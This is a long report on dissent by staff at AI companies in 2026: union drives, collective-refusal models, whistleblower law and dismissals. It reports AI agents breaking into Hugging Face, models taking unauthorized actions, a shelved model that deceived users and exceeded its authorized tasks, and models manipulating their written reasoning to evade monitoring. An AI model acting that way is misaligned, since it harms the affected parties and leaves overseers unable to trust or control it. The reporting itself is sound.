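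The talks made no progress, and on November 12 two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union official said managers had treated the issue as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. By December organizers were preparing for a vote that would cover about 1,200 people. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that the organizers want a right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds.

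They are thinking mainly of military and surveillance work, where such a right is fairly easy to define because a manager can move an engineer from a Pentagon contract to a medical project. Excusing people from making AI more capable is much harder, because at a company that trains one general model for everything, most technical staff contribute to the next version.

British law also limits what a union can gain from compulsory recognition. An employer forced to recognize a union must bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over what it makes. Google could therefore lose the ballot and still refuse to discuss its model training schedule. The union would need a voluntary agreement to have any say over that, and might get one by pressing hard on pay and then offering to accept less in exchange.

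### Waiting for someone else to go first

Many people would join a protest only if enough of their colleagues did. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled the consequences by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose ten researchers are deciding whether to refuse to work on their company's next model. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must refuse before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 9, so the first researcher refuses alone. That is enough for the second, whose threshold is 1. Those two refusals are enough for the third, and the chain continues until all ten have refused.

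Suppose the second researcher were slightly more cautious, with a threshold of 2 instead of 1. The first researcher would still refuse, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to refuse, so the protest would end there. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of people who refuse would fall from ten to one. A manager would probably conclude that the company had a single malcontent, when nine other people were willing to join in.

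In the public version, two of the researchers each needed two others to join, and each was waiting for the other. The researchers can fix this by signing privately, on the condition that enough others sign too. Each tells an organizer how many others they would need, and the organizer looks for the largest group whose members would all be satisfied. If all ten refuse together, each has nine companions, which is enough for even the most cautious, so the organizer can announce all ten at once.

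Private signing doesn't help if people are truly unwilling. Suppose that, among the original ten, the researcher with a threshold of 5 would never refuse, however many others did. In public, the five people with thresholds of 0 to 4 would refuse and the chain would stop, because the next person needs to see six refusals. Private signing would also produce a group of five, since any larger group would include someone whose threshold was higher than the number of other people in it.

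Pacing the Frontier avoided the problem of who goes first in a similar way. Staff circulated it before publication and it appeared with more than 1,000 signatures, so nobody had to sign publicly alone. Only 190 more people had signed by August 2. Schulman wrote that he had signed partly because the letter "helps establish common knowledge", meaning that people now know their colleagues are worried, and know that their colleagues know this too. They might therefore want fewer people to join them before doing something riskier.

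### Pledges to stop if others do

Michaël Trazzi used the same idea when he went on hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office in September 2025. According to Particle News, he wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise publicly to release no new frontier models if rival companies promised the same. A company gives up very little by making such a promise, because it has to stop only if its competitors do too.

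*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, describes a pledge in which researchers would promise to stop advancing AI capability for a set number of months if at least a given number of people at each frontier company made the same promise. They could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would verify where signers worked and publish a running total for each company without naming it. It would reveal the signers' names only if every company reached the target.

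The author suggests seven companies, including xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. That would address the worry that rivals would race ahead, but it would also let the least worried company block the plan. If the target is 100 people at each company, and 1,000 sign at Anthropic but only 99 at xAI, nobody stops work. This is a realistic problem, because Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing from the signatories of Pacing the Frontier, even though signing it was a far smaller commitment. Researchers in China might face consequences worse than losing their jobs.

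There are practical difficulties even in the United States. Many researchers there are foreign, and those on some work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. The author also had no way to check that a signer worked at a company without risking the company finding out. A leaked list could get signers sacked before they had stopped anything.

Finally, people who sign in private may change their minds when they have to act. They might find it easy to promise to walk out if 100 people at DeepSeek do, because they never expect that to happen. The author thinks the running totals would be useful anyway, since governments would learn more from a conditional promise to give up several months' work than from another signature on a letter. A very low total would also be useful, because it would weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself.

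For now this is only a proposal. The author couldn't lead the project and wanted to start with a survey of what researchers would be willing to sign.

### How long will researchers be hard to replace?

Staff had leverage over Google in 2018 and OpenAI in 2023 because both companies depended on many researchers and engineers they couldn't easily replace. That dependence may be declining. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios.

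One reader of the pledge proposal worried that progress might already depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that a walkout would still slow the companies down, but agreed that researchers might be running out of time to have a major impact. Mowshowitz also expects employees to lose leverage over time and has urged them to organize now.

If they are right, staff who hope to use their leverage face a hard choice about when to act. The danger these staff most fear is AI that automates AI research. The evidence for it will be strongest when that automation is well advanced, but by then their threat to leave will be weaker. Suppose a walkout by 100 researchers would delay the next model by six months today, but by only two weeks once AI does most of the work. The researchers could demand a long delay for safety testing now, but later they might struggle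 to get even two weeks.

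## What does speaking out cost, and what does the law protect?

Until May 2024, researchers who left OpenAI and then criticized it risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI gave up the power to take those shares after the press exposed it. But staff who object can still lose their jobs and the shares they have yet to earn. The law protects few people whose only complaint is that their employer is moving too fast.

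### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity (a stake in the company) and asked people who left to sign an exit agreement. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that this included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticize the company or even mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then criticized OpenAI, could lose all the equity they had already earned (their vested equity). Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he risked losing about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

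Researchers who resigned kept their shares if they signed the agreement and said nothing. The agreement did little to stop people leaving but gave them a strong reason not to explain why they had left. Journalists who asked also couldn't find out why the researchers wouldn't answer.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power to take back vested equity. Whatever he knew, a threat like this can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

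Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had promised not to criticize each other. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* quoted Jacob Hilton, a former employee, who credited the company for the change but warned that staff "may still fear other forms of retaliation for disclosure", such as dismissal or a lawsuit.

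Confidentiality agreements, which forbid staff to reveal company secrets, were a separate problem. They are reasonable if the secret is how to train a model, but the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported complaints that the agreements were broad enough to stop people raising concerns outside their companies. In July 2024, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's contracts had required staff to get permission before giving information to federal regulators. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such reports.

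Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too. That July, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that some severance agreements had included them, but that the company had never tied them to vested equity. He said it was removing the terms and wouldn't enforce the old ones.

### Vesting, share sales and Anthropic's listing

Shares usually vest over several years, and new employees often get nothing if they leave before the first vesting date, called the cliff. Suppose an engineer receives 48,000 shares that vest at 1,000 a month, with a cliff at six months. After four months the engineer would leave with nothing, as Jacob Coxon did. After two years they would keep 24,000 shares and give up the other 24,000. Any employee who quits early gives up their unvested shares, whether or not they criticize the company. OpenAI's old terms also put the 24,000 vested shares at risk.

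Vested shares in a private company are also hard to sell. Staff generally have to wait until the company arranges a sale to investors, and the company can decide who takes part. OpenAI's documents had let it exclude former employees from these sales, which could leave them with shares they couldn't sell. In June 2024 OpenAI said it would treat current and former staff alike.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market on November 19, 2026, after the company sold them to investors at $83 each, the Associated Press reported. Staff of a newly listed company often have to wait up to six months before they can sell. After any such wait, an Anthropic employee with vested shares can resign, criticize the company and sell the shares on the market without the company's help, which makes it easier for long-serving staff to leave.

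The listing does much less for people whose shares haven't vested. By December 4 the price was about 45% above the $83 offer price, according to Fortune. The 24,000 unvested shares in the example would have risen in value from about $2 million to $2.9 million in two weeks, so resigning would have cost $900,000 more. A fall in the price would make resigning less expensive. Employees with a lot of shares also have a financial reason to hope that governments don't slow their company down, and they may find it hard to tell how much this affects their views.

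### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the research group that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

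All three had spoken openly about risk in the weeks before they were fired. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) collected some of their posts. Balesni wrote on September 10 that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Wang replied to Coxon's resignation by saying how dangerous it was to speed towards recursive self-improvement. About three weeks before he lost his job, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy that the company allowed him to say so.

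OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Straits Times reported that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organization that evaluates AI models. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a similar allegation from the Journal's sources. OpenAI didn't publish its evidence. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported the company's fuller response a week later. In it, OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

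The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had given her the access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it once she no longer needed it, but the department hadn't finished doing so.
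- Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter said he had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported.

They published the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on October 8 and addressed it to the three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. They denied leaking a story about the company's Astra model to The Information, a technology publication. They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, and feared that it might use the dismissals to justify cutting METR off. Their broadest complaint was that nobody at OpenAI could know what was allowed if conduct that was normal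 in September was grounds for dismissal in October.

OpenAI replied the next day that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) also quoted the company as saying its inquiry had found a significant breach of trust, beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI praised their willingness to challenge ideas and said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors.

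### What the dismissals do and don't establish

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, citing their handling of information. The staff's public warnings are on record. The two sides disagree about what, if anything, the three did wrong and why the company acted. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the three consider the stated grounds a pretext.

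Some critics reached the same conclusion before hearing from them. On the day the news broke, Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who contrasted Altman's talk of slowing down with the alleged firing of people hired to keep the public safe. The timing is suspicious, but there was little other evidence at that point.

There is also evidence against the simplest version of the charge. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees had signed Pacing the Frontier, and several others had called publicly for a slowdown without losing their jobs. OpenAI therefore left most of the people who voiced concern about pace alone. But it could still have applied its information rules more strictly to people it found troublesome. To test this, an investigator would need to know whether colleagues who shared similar material but kept quiet about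 risk also lost their jobs.

An outsider can't find that out, because OpenAI holds the records of its investigation and the three people it dismissed may not be free to publish everything they know. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, made a similar point about safety incidents, arguing that AI companies alone decide for now what the public learns about them.

News of a dismissal could deter other staff from objecting, whatever the company's motive. In the game described earlier, raising *c*, the harm a researcher suffers by objecting, from 0.1 to 0.3 tripled the chance of success they needed before an objection was worth making. Suppose *c* consists entirely of the risk of dismissal, and that dismissal would be twice as bad for the researcher as a slowdown would be good. If the news raises the researcher's estimate of that risk from 5% to 15%, *c* goes from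 0.1 to 0.3. An innocent explanation that nobody can check would do little to lower that estimate.

Wang urged employees to "take a stand now", Forlini reported. The clearest public response came from Congress, where by October 31 twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until there was independent oversight (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Their letter couldn't compel OpenAI to do either, though it could embarrass the company.

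### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute two years earlier. In April 2024, The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* first reported that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of Jan Leike's Superalignment team.

By his account, he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets, and had shared it with board members. He said the company later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. The document he allegedly leaked was about preparing for advanced AI, and he had sent it to three outside researchers for comments after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI said the concerns he raised hadn't led to his departure.

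The company also objected to how he had discussed policy. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Aschenbrenner had told a think tank and a friend that AGI would probably become a government project. Aschenbrenner said such discussions were normal at OpenAI, and that several dozen former colleagues agreed. Mowshowitz thought the company had looked for an excuse, but he relied largely on Aschenbrenner's account.

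In both disputes OpenAI cited information shared with outsiders, and the people it dismissed said they had removed the sensitive parts and followed normal practice. The company and the former employees may both have been telling the truth as they saw it. At a company where people routinely discuss their work with outside experts, many of them will break a strict rule on sharing information, and managers can choose when to enforce it.

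If Korbak's account is right, his dismissal is more worrying for outside oversight than Aschenbrenner's case, because Korbak was the contact for an investigator OpenAI had invited in, while Aschenbrenner had chosen his own outside readers. Aschenbrenner's memo was about theft, so we can't infer much from his case or Wang's email access about how OpenAI would treat someone who only asked it to slow down.

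### California's SB 53

Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid some reasons. The whistleblower law written most directly for AI companies is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026.

The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its whistleblower section covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include injuries caused by losing control of a model. A safety tester is probably covered, but a pretraining engineer like Coxon may well not be.

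A covered employee can report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's own rules, which require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In either case, the employee needs reasonable cause for the belief but doesn't have to be right. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must also come about in one of a limited set of ways, such as through help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

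The employee may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The company may not punish the employee for reporting or use a contract to prevent the report. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

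Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses with the company's officers and directors at least every quarter, except with anyone the report accuses. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline in 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), but the law adds deadlines. It doesn't require the company to stop work during the investigation or to accept what the employee says.

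Korbak and Balesni probably had jobs that SB 53 covers. But METR is a private nonprofit, not a federal authority, so the law may not have protected contact with it, even if that contact was the true reason for Korbak's dismissal. They would have a stronger case if they could show that warnings to their own managers had contributed.

### New York, Congress and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The act has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York must rely on the state's general labour law. That law is broader than SB 53 in one important way, because it protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the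 company has broken no law. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, but usually have to try telling the employer before they go to a public body.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would create national protections for employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Staff could not sign these rights away, and someone who won a case under it could get their job back with double the lost pay.

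The European Union's general whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2, 2026. It protects former employees and contractors as well as staff. Employers with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive defines a breach as something that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the rules. The second part could matter to a researcher who thinks a company is technically meeting the AI Act's duty to reduce serious risks while ignoring its purpose. An American employee can send a report to the European Commission's AI Office, but would struggle to challenge a dismissal in San Francisco under European law.

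Google DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU and fall under British law, which protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is "likely to be endangered", even if no law has been broken. But tribunals have tended to read "likely" as more probable than not, so a researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 10% could fail that test.

### An engineer who objects to a lawful training run

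Suppose an engineer in San Francisco helps train models at a large AI company. The company's next training run will produce a much more capable model. The company has run every test in its safety framework and is not breaking any law. The engineer thinks that the company is going too fast and that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years.

*The engineer tells a manager.* SB 53 probably doesn't protect the engineer, whose job is to make the model more capable. California's general whistleblower law covers everyone, but the engineer would have to believe that the company was breaking a law or regulation. The company could therefore dismiss the engineer for the objection. SB 53 would cover a safety tester with the same opinion, but the tester would still have to show a specific danger. The law is less than a year old, so courts have had little chance to say how specific the danger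 must be. "This model helped a novice design a virus in yesterday's test" looks specific enough, but "We are moving faster than we can understand" probably isn't.

*The engineer tells a regulator.* The law permits reports to the attorney general and federal agencies, but they must meet the same tests as a report to a manager. The Straits Times reported that one such agency, the Federal Trade Commission, had opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. But a regulator can't enforce a limit on the pace of AI development if no such limit exists. Leading AI companies signed a safety pledge at the White House that week, which President Trump called "morally binding", but an employee who reports that a company broke the pledge isn't reporting a violation of law. If the engineer hands over trade secrets, federal law gives immunity only if they go in confidence to the government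 or a lawyer, for the purpose of reporting a suspected violation of law.

*The engineer tells a journalist.* SB 53 doesn't protect telling a journalist, even for a safety tester who has found a specific danger. An engineer who reveals confidential test results could lose their job and face a lawsuit. Giving only an opinion is safer. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, which might protect an engineer who campaigns for a law to slow AI development. But the company could say it dismissed them for another reason.

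| Law | Tells a manager | Tells a regulator | Tells a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Only safety staff, and only about a specific danger or a breach of SB 53 | Same | No |
| General labour law (New York) | Any employee, about a specific danger or a broken law | Same, usually after telling the employer | No |
| Whistleblower directive (EU) | Breaches of the AI Act, or acts that defeat its purpose | Same | Only if earlier reports got no proper action, or in cases such as imminent danger |
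| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Any employee, about a broken federal law or a poor response to a specific danger | Same | No |

An employee who wants the company to speed up would have even less protection, since a delay rarely breaks a safety rule or creates the kind of danger these laws describe.

Legislators have reason to draw the line here, because a court can decide whether a company skipped a test. If the law also protected sincere objections to speed, courts would have to decide which objections to a business strategy deserve protection. Employees in any industry could then claim that their employer had punished them for opposing a strategy they thought dangerous. But governments have set few rules about the pace of AI development, so an employee may foresee a disaster that the company is still legally free to risk.

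The company's own promises can fill some of this gap, because SB 53 makes them enforceable. A safety tester who learns that a run resumed without a test the company's framework requires can report a breach of the law. If the framework didn't require the test, the tester would have no such breach to report. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development, which also removed a possible ground for a protected complaint.

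Anthropic's listing gave its staff another legal protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be shareholder fraud or violations of SEC rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. If Anthropic told investors that it always finished a particular safety test before training a larger model, an engineer who knew this was false could report it, whether or not their job involved safety. The Act would not protect the same engineer for arguing that the company was moving too fast even when it had properly completed the test.

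## Has dissent inside AI companies changed decisions about pace?

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of 2026 warning that AI was advancing too fast. Both companies slowed some of their work during the year, but the warnings did not necessarily cause the slowdowns. The evidence that staff changed a decision is strongest for OpenAI's politics, where employees say they did and at least one critic of the result agrees. It is much weaker for training, which largely determines how fast AI capability grows.

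| Decision in 2026 | Kind | What staff had said | What else could explain it | Case for staff influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to halt (February) | Training policy | One team leader resigned with a general complaint about values | Competition | None |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training (summer) | Training | More than 1,100 had asked for tools to slow AI | Their own models' break-ins | Weak |
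| OpenAI starts training a stronger model (August 28) | Training | The same letter | Competition | None |
| Amodei calls for pacing (September) | Words, plus access for outside evaluators | The letter and Coxon's resignation | The break-ins, faster progress and Amodei's own views | Moderate |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Release | No known public dispute | Poor test results | Strong for testers' work, weak for dissent |
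| Brockman cancels a $25 million donation (by October) | Politics | Researchers had criticized the recipient | Public backlash against AI | Fairly strong |
| OpenAI backs a California auditing bill (by October) | Politics | Employees had pushed it to accept regulation | Regulation looked inevitable | Fairly strong |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (by November) | Training | Its head of alignment had said development was becoming too fast | Security, and leaders who agreed | Weak to moderate |
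| Altman and Brockman propose capability limits (November 30) | Words | Some wanted to stop training altogether | The chief scientist's own proposal | Weak |

### What would have happened anyway?

In mid-September the heads of several rival AI companies said that development needed to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that they said this after Jacob Coxon resigned. But so many employees spoke up in 2026 that almost any decision came after somebody's warning. To credit the staff with a decision, we need some idea of what the companies would have done if the staff had kept quiet.

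Suppose an AI company's models have broken into another firm's computers. The company has a 90% chance of pausing some training if its staff say nothing, and a 95% chance if they protest (all figures here are invented). If it pauses after a protest, the chance that the protest made the difference is only about one in 19. Now suppose an executive has a 20% chance of cancelling a political donation if nobody objects, and a 60% chance if researchers object publicly. If the executive cancels after they object, the chance that the objection made the difference is two in three.

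Nobody outside the companies knows how often dissent has changed decisions about pace. The best evidence comes from decisions on which executives had previously wanted something different, because leaders who already share their staff's worries might act without pressure from them. Many leaders shared those worries in 2026. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed the same letter as their employees.

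### Anthropic drops its pledge to halt

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to halt development of more capable models if it could not control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate if it stopped alone. The new policy still provides for a delay when Anthropic is ahead, but only until it has used up its lead or can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic had a two-month lead, the policy would require a delay of about two months at most.

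Mrinank Sharma had resigned earlier that month, but he did not ask Anthropic to slow down. Other staff may have argued privately for keeping the pledge, but if so, they did not succeed. Some may have been glad that it was dropped, because a company that promises to stop alone might well break the promise when its rivals get close.

By June, Anthropic was instead proposing a slowdown. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out that this would need rival companies and several governments to accept the same limits at the same time. The Next Web noted that the staff letter, which appeared a month later, built directly on Anthropic's call for a verifiable way to pause. The signers who worked at Anthropic were therefore asking for something their employer had already proposed.

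### The summer's pauses

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had acted without authorization. OpenAI then put a two-week pause on some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic suspended outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and, briefly, its in-house tests. It also stopped training those models in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. By September 1 it had resumed most of this work.

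Some people in the industry credited the staff letter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quoted the reaction of Roon, a pseudonymous commentator who many believe works at OpenAI: "Pacing the frontier success story?" Roon hoped that next time the companies would act before they lost control of a model, not after. In a later article, Nolan wrote that the companies had paused partly in response to the letter.

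The break-ins are a better explanation for the pauses. Nolan reported that they had also prompted the letter, so they may have caused both. The signers hadn't asked any company to pause, and what the companies paused closely matches the break-ins. Anthropic told Axios that it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sealed-off environments in which its models run. It had started moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before the letter.

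Staff may still have affected how long the pauses lasted or how much the companies disclosed about them. Anthropic had argued that it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules, so admitting to a pause was a change. Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI over the pace of development, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

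On August 28, a month after 330 of its employees signed the letter, OpenAI began training the model it later described as significantly more powerful than Astra. If dissent had changed OpenAI's pace of development, we would expect to see the effect here. OpenAI may have started later than it first planned, or with more safeguards, but outsiders don't know the original schedule.

In September, Sam Altman said OpenAI now draws up a full safety plan before it begins any reinforcement-learning experiment that could make its models much more capable. According to 吕's summary of the announcement in *保安全还是保速度？* (2026), such a review might previously have come only before release. Many worried staff would welcome the change, because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer has used it. Altman's stated reasons were that capability was rising steeply and that the public needed to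 be able to trust the leading companies.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

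OpenAI's employees clearly influenced this decision, because they ran the tests, but they may not have had to dissent. There is no public sign that the safety staff talked executives out of releasing the model. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions would also have been a poor product, particularly two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company.

The case shows why it can be easier for testers to stop a release than for a researcher to stop a training run. Jain could compare the model's results with a standard OpenAI had already accepted, and did not have to convince Altman that AI in general was advancing too fast.

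The decision had a limited effect on pace. Withholding one model doesn't stop a company from training the next, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### OpenAI's politics

In April, Fortune (2026) described Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies the AI industry likes. Some researchers openly criticized the group. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported on October 2 that Brockman had then scrapped plans to give it another $25 million. OpenAI had also recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. But according to Axios, the New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI in early September of fighting such audits in other states, including Massachusetts.

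This is the best-documented case of staff influence in 2026. Employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation and candidates who supported it. Executives had previously wanted something different, and the researchers had criticized the group that lost the donation.

In the game described earlier, an objection needs leverage, which the researchers also had. Few people can do their work, and some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Curi reported that top researchers also get favourable vesting schedules, so they may forfeit less than other staff if they leave. An OpenAI investor said chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

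OpenAI disagreed. A spokesperson said the company has a lot of internal debate, but that "what ultimately drives our policy positions is what we're seeing in our own technology", including the speed of its progress.

That explanation is hard to separate from the employees' account, because someone has to interpret test results before a company can use them to decide which bill to support. At OpenAI, researchers do much of the interpreting. In a policy statement, the company cited an essay by Pachocki alongside Astra's capabilities and early evidence that AI was speeding up research.

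A more cynical explanation is that OpenAI was adapting to political pressure. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives were responding to a backlash against AI and to scrutiny of the security incidents. Since some regulation looked inevitable, they preferred to shape it. Backing a bill at the last moment fits this account, especially if the bill was likely to pass anyway. The cancelled donation fits less well, because supporting friendly politicians is one way to shape the rules, though Brockman may have decided that the publicity hurt OpenAI more than the money helped.

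Some policymakers in Washington are frustrated with the result and see AI companies as inconsistent because the companies oppose proposals at some points and support them at others. One source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. This is useful evidence because the source regrets the researchers' influence and has no obvious reason to flatter them. But it is one anonymous opinion, and a White House official contradicted it, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and pointing to a safety accord the company had just signed with the president.

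The complaint identifies a real disadvantage of staff influence. If OpenAI agrees to a testing scheme and its top scientists then object, officials can't be sure the agreement will last. But a company whose scientists might leave over a bad deal has a believable reason to refuse one. Curi reported that researchers had also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

The researchers' influence also had limits. OpenAI dismissed three safety staff on October 1. Curi saw this as a sign of how much dissent the company would tolerate, although OpenAI said the reason was mishandled information. Neither the donation nor the bills slowed the training of any model, though a law on audits might eventually do so if auditors could delay a training run.

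### Leaders who already agreed

Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* on September 6 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning its models write out before they act. Pachocki explained that this method was becoming less reliable because the models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing it down. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards.

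Pachocki's essay may not count as dissent, even though Axios reported an "existential debate" inside OpenAI over how fast to go. He directs the company's research and published the essay on its website. He also wrote that OpenAI was steering its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. The company had started training its stronger model nine days earlier.

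Pachocki's tone had certainly changed. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) had opened OpenAI's plan by comparing AI to the arrival of electricity in a rural American town. The break-in at Hugging Face and the staff letter came in between. AI was also doing more of OpenAI's research. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. People still had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. These figures support OpenAI's claim that it was responding to its technology.

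Six days after Pachocki's essay appeared, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He said two things had convinced him: AI's much faster progress since roughly the summer, which he attributed to AI helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

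Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training. He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

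Amodei's two reasons did not include pressure from staff, but it probably played some part. On September 1, Anthropic noted that many of its employees had signed the July letter and promised to say more about pacing in the coming weeks. It kept that promise with the essay, whose title echoed the letter's. Coxon resigned a week after the promise, so his resignation can't have been the original reason for the essay and at most affected its timing and wording.

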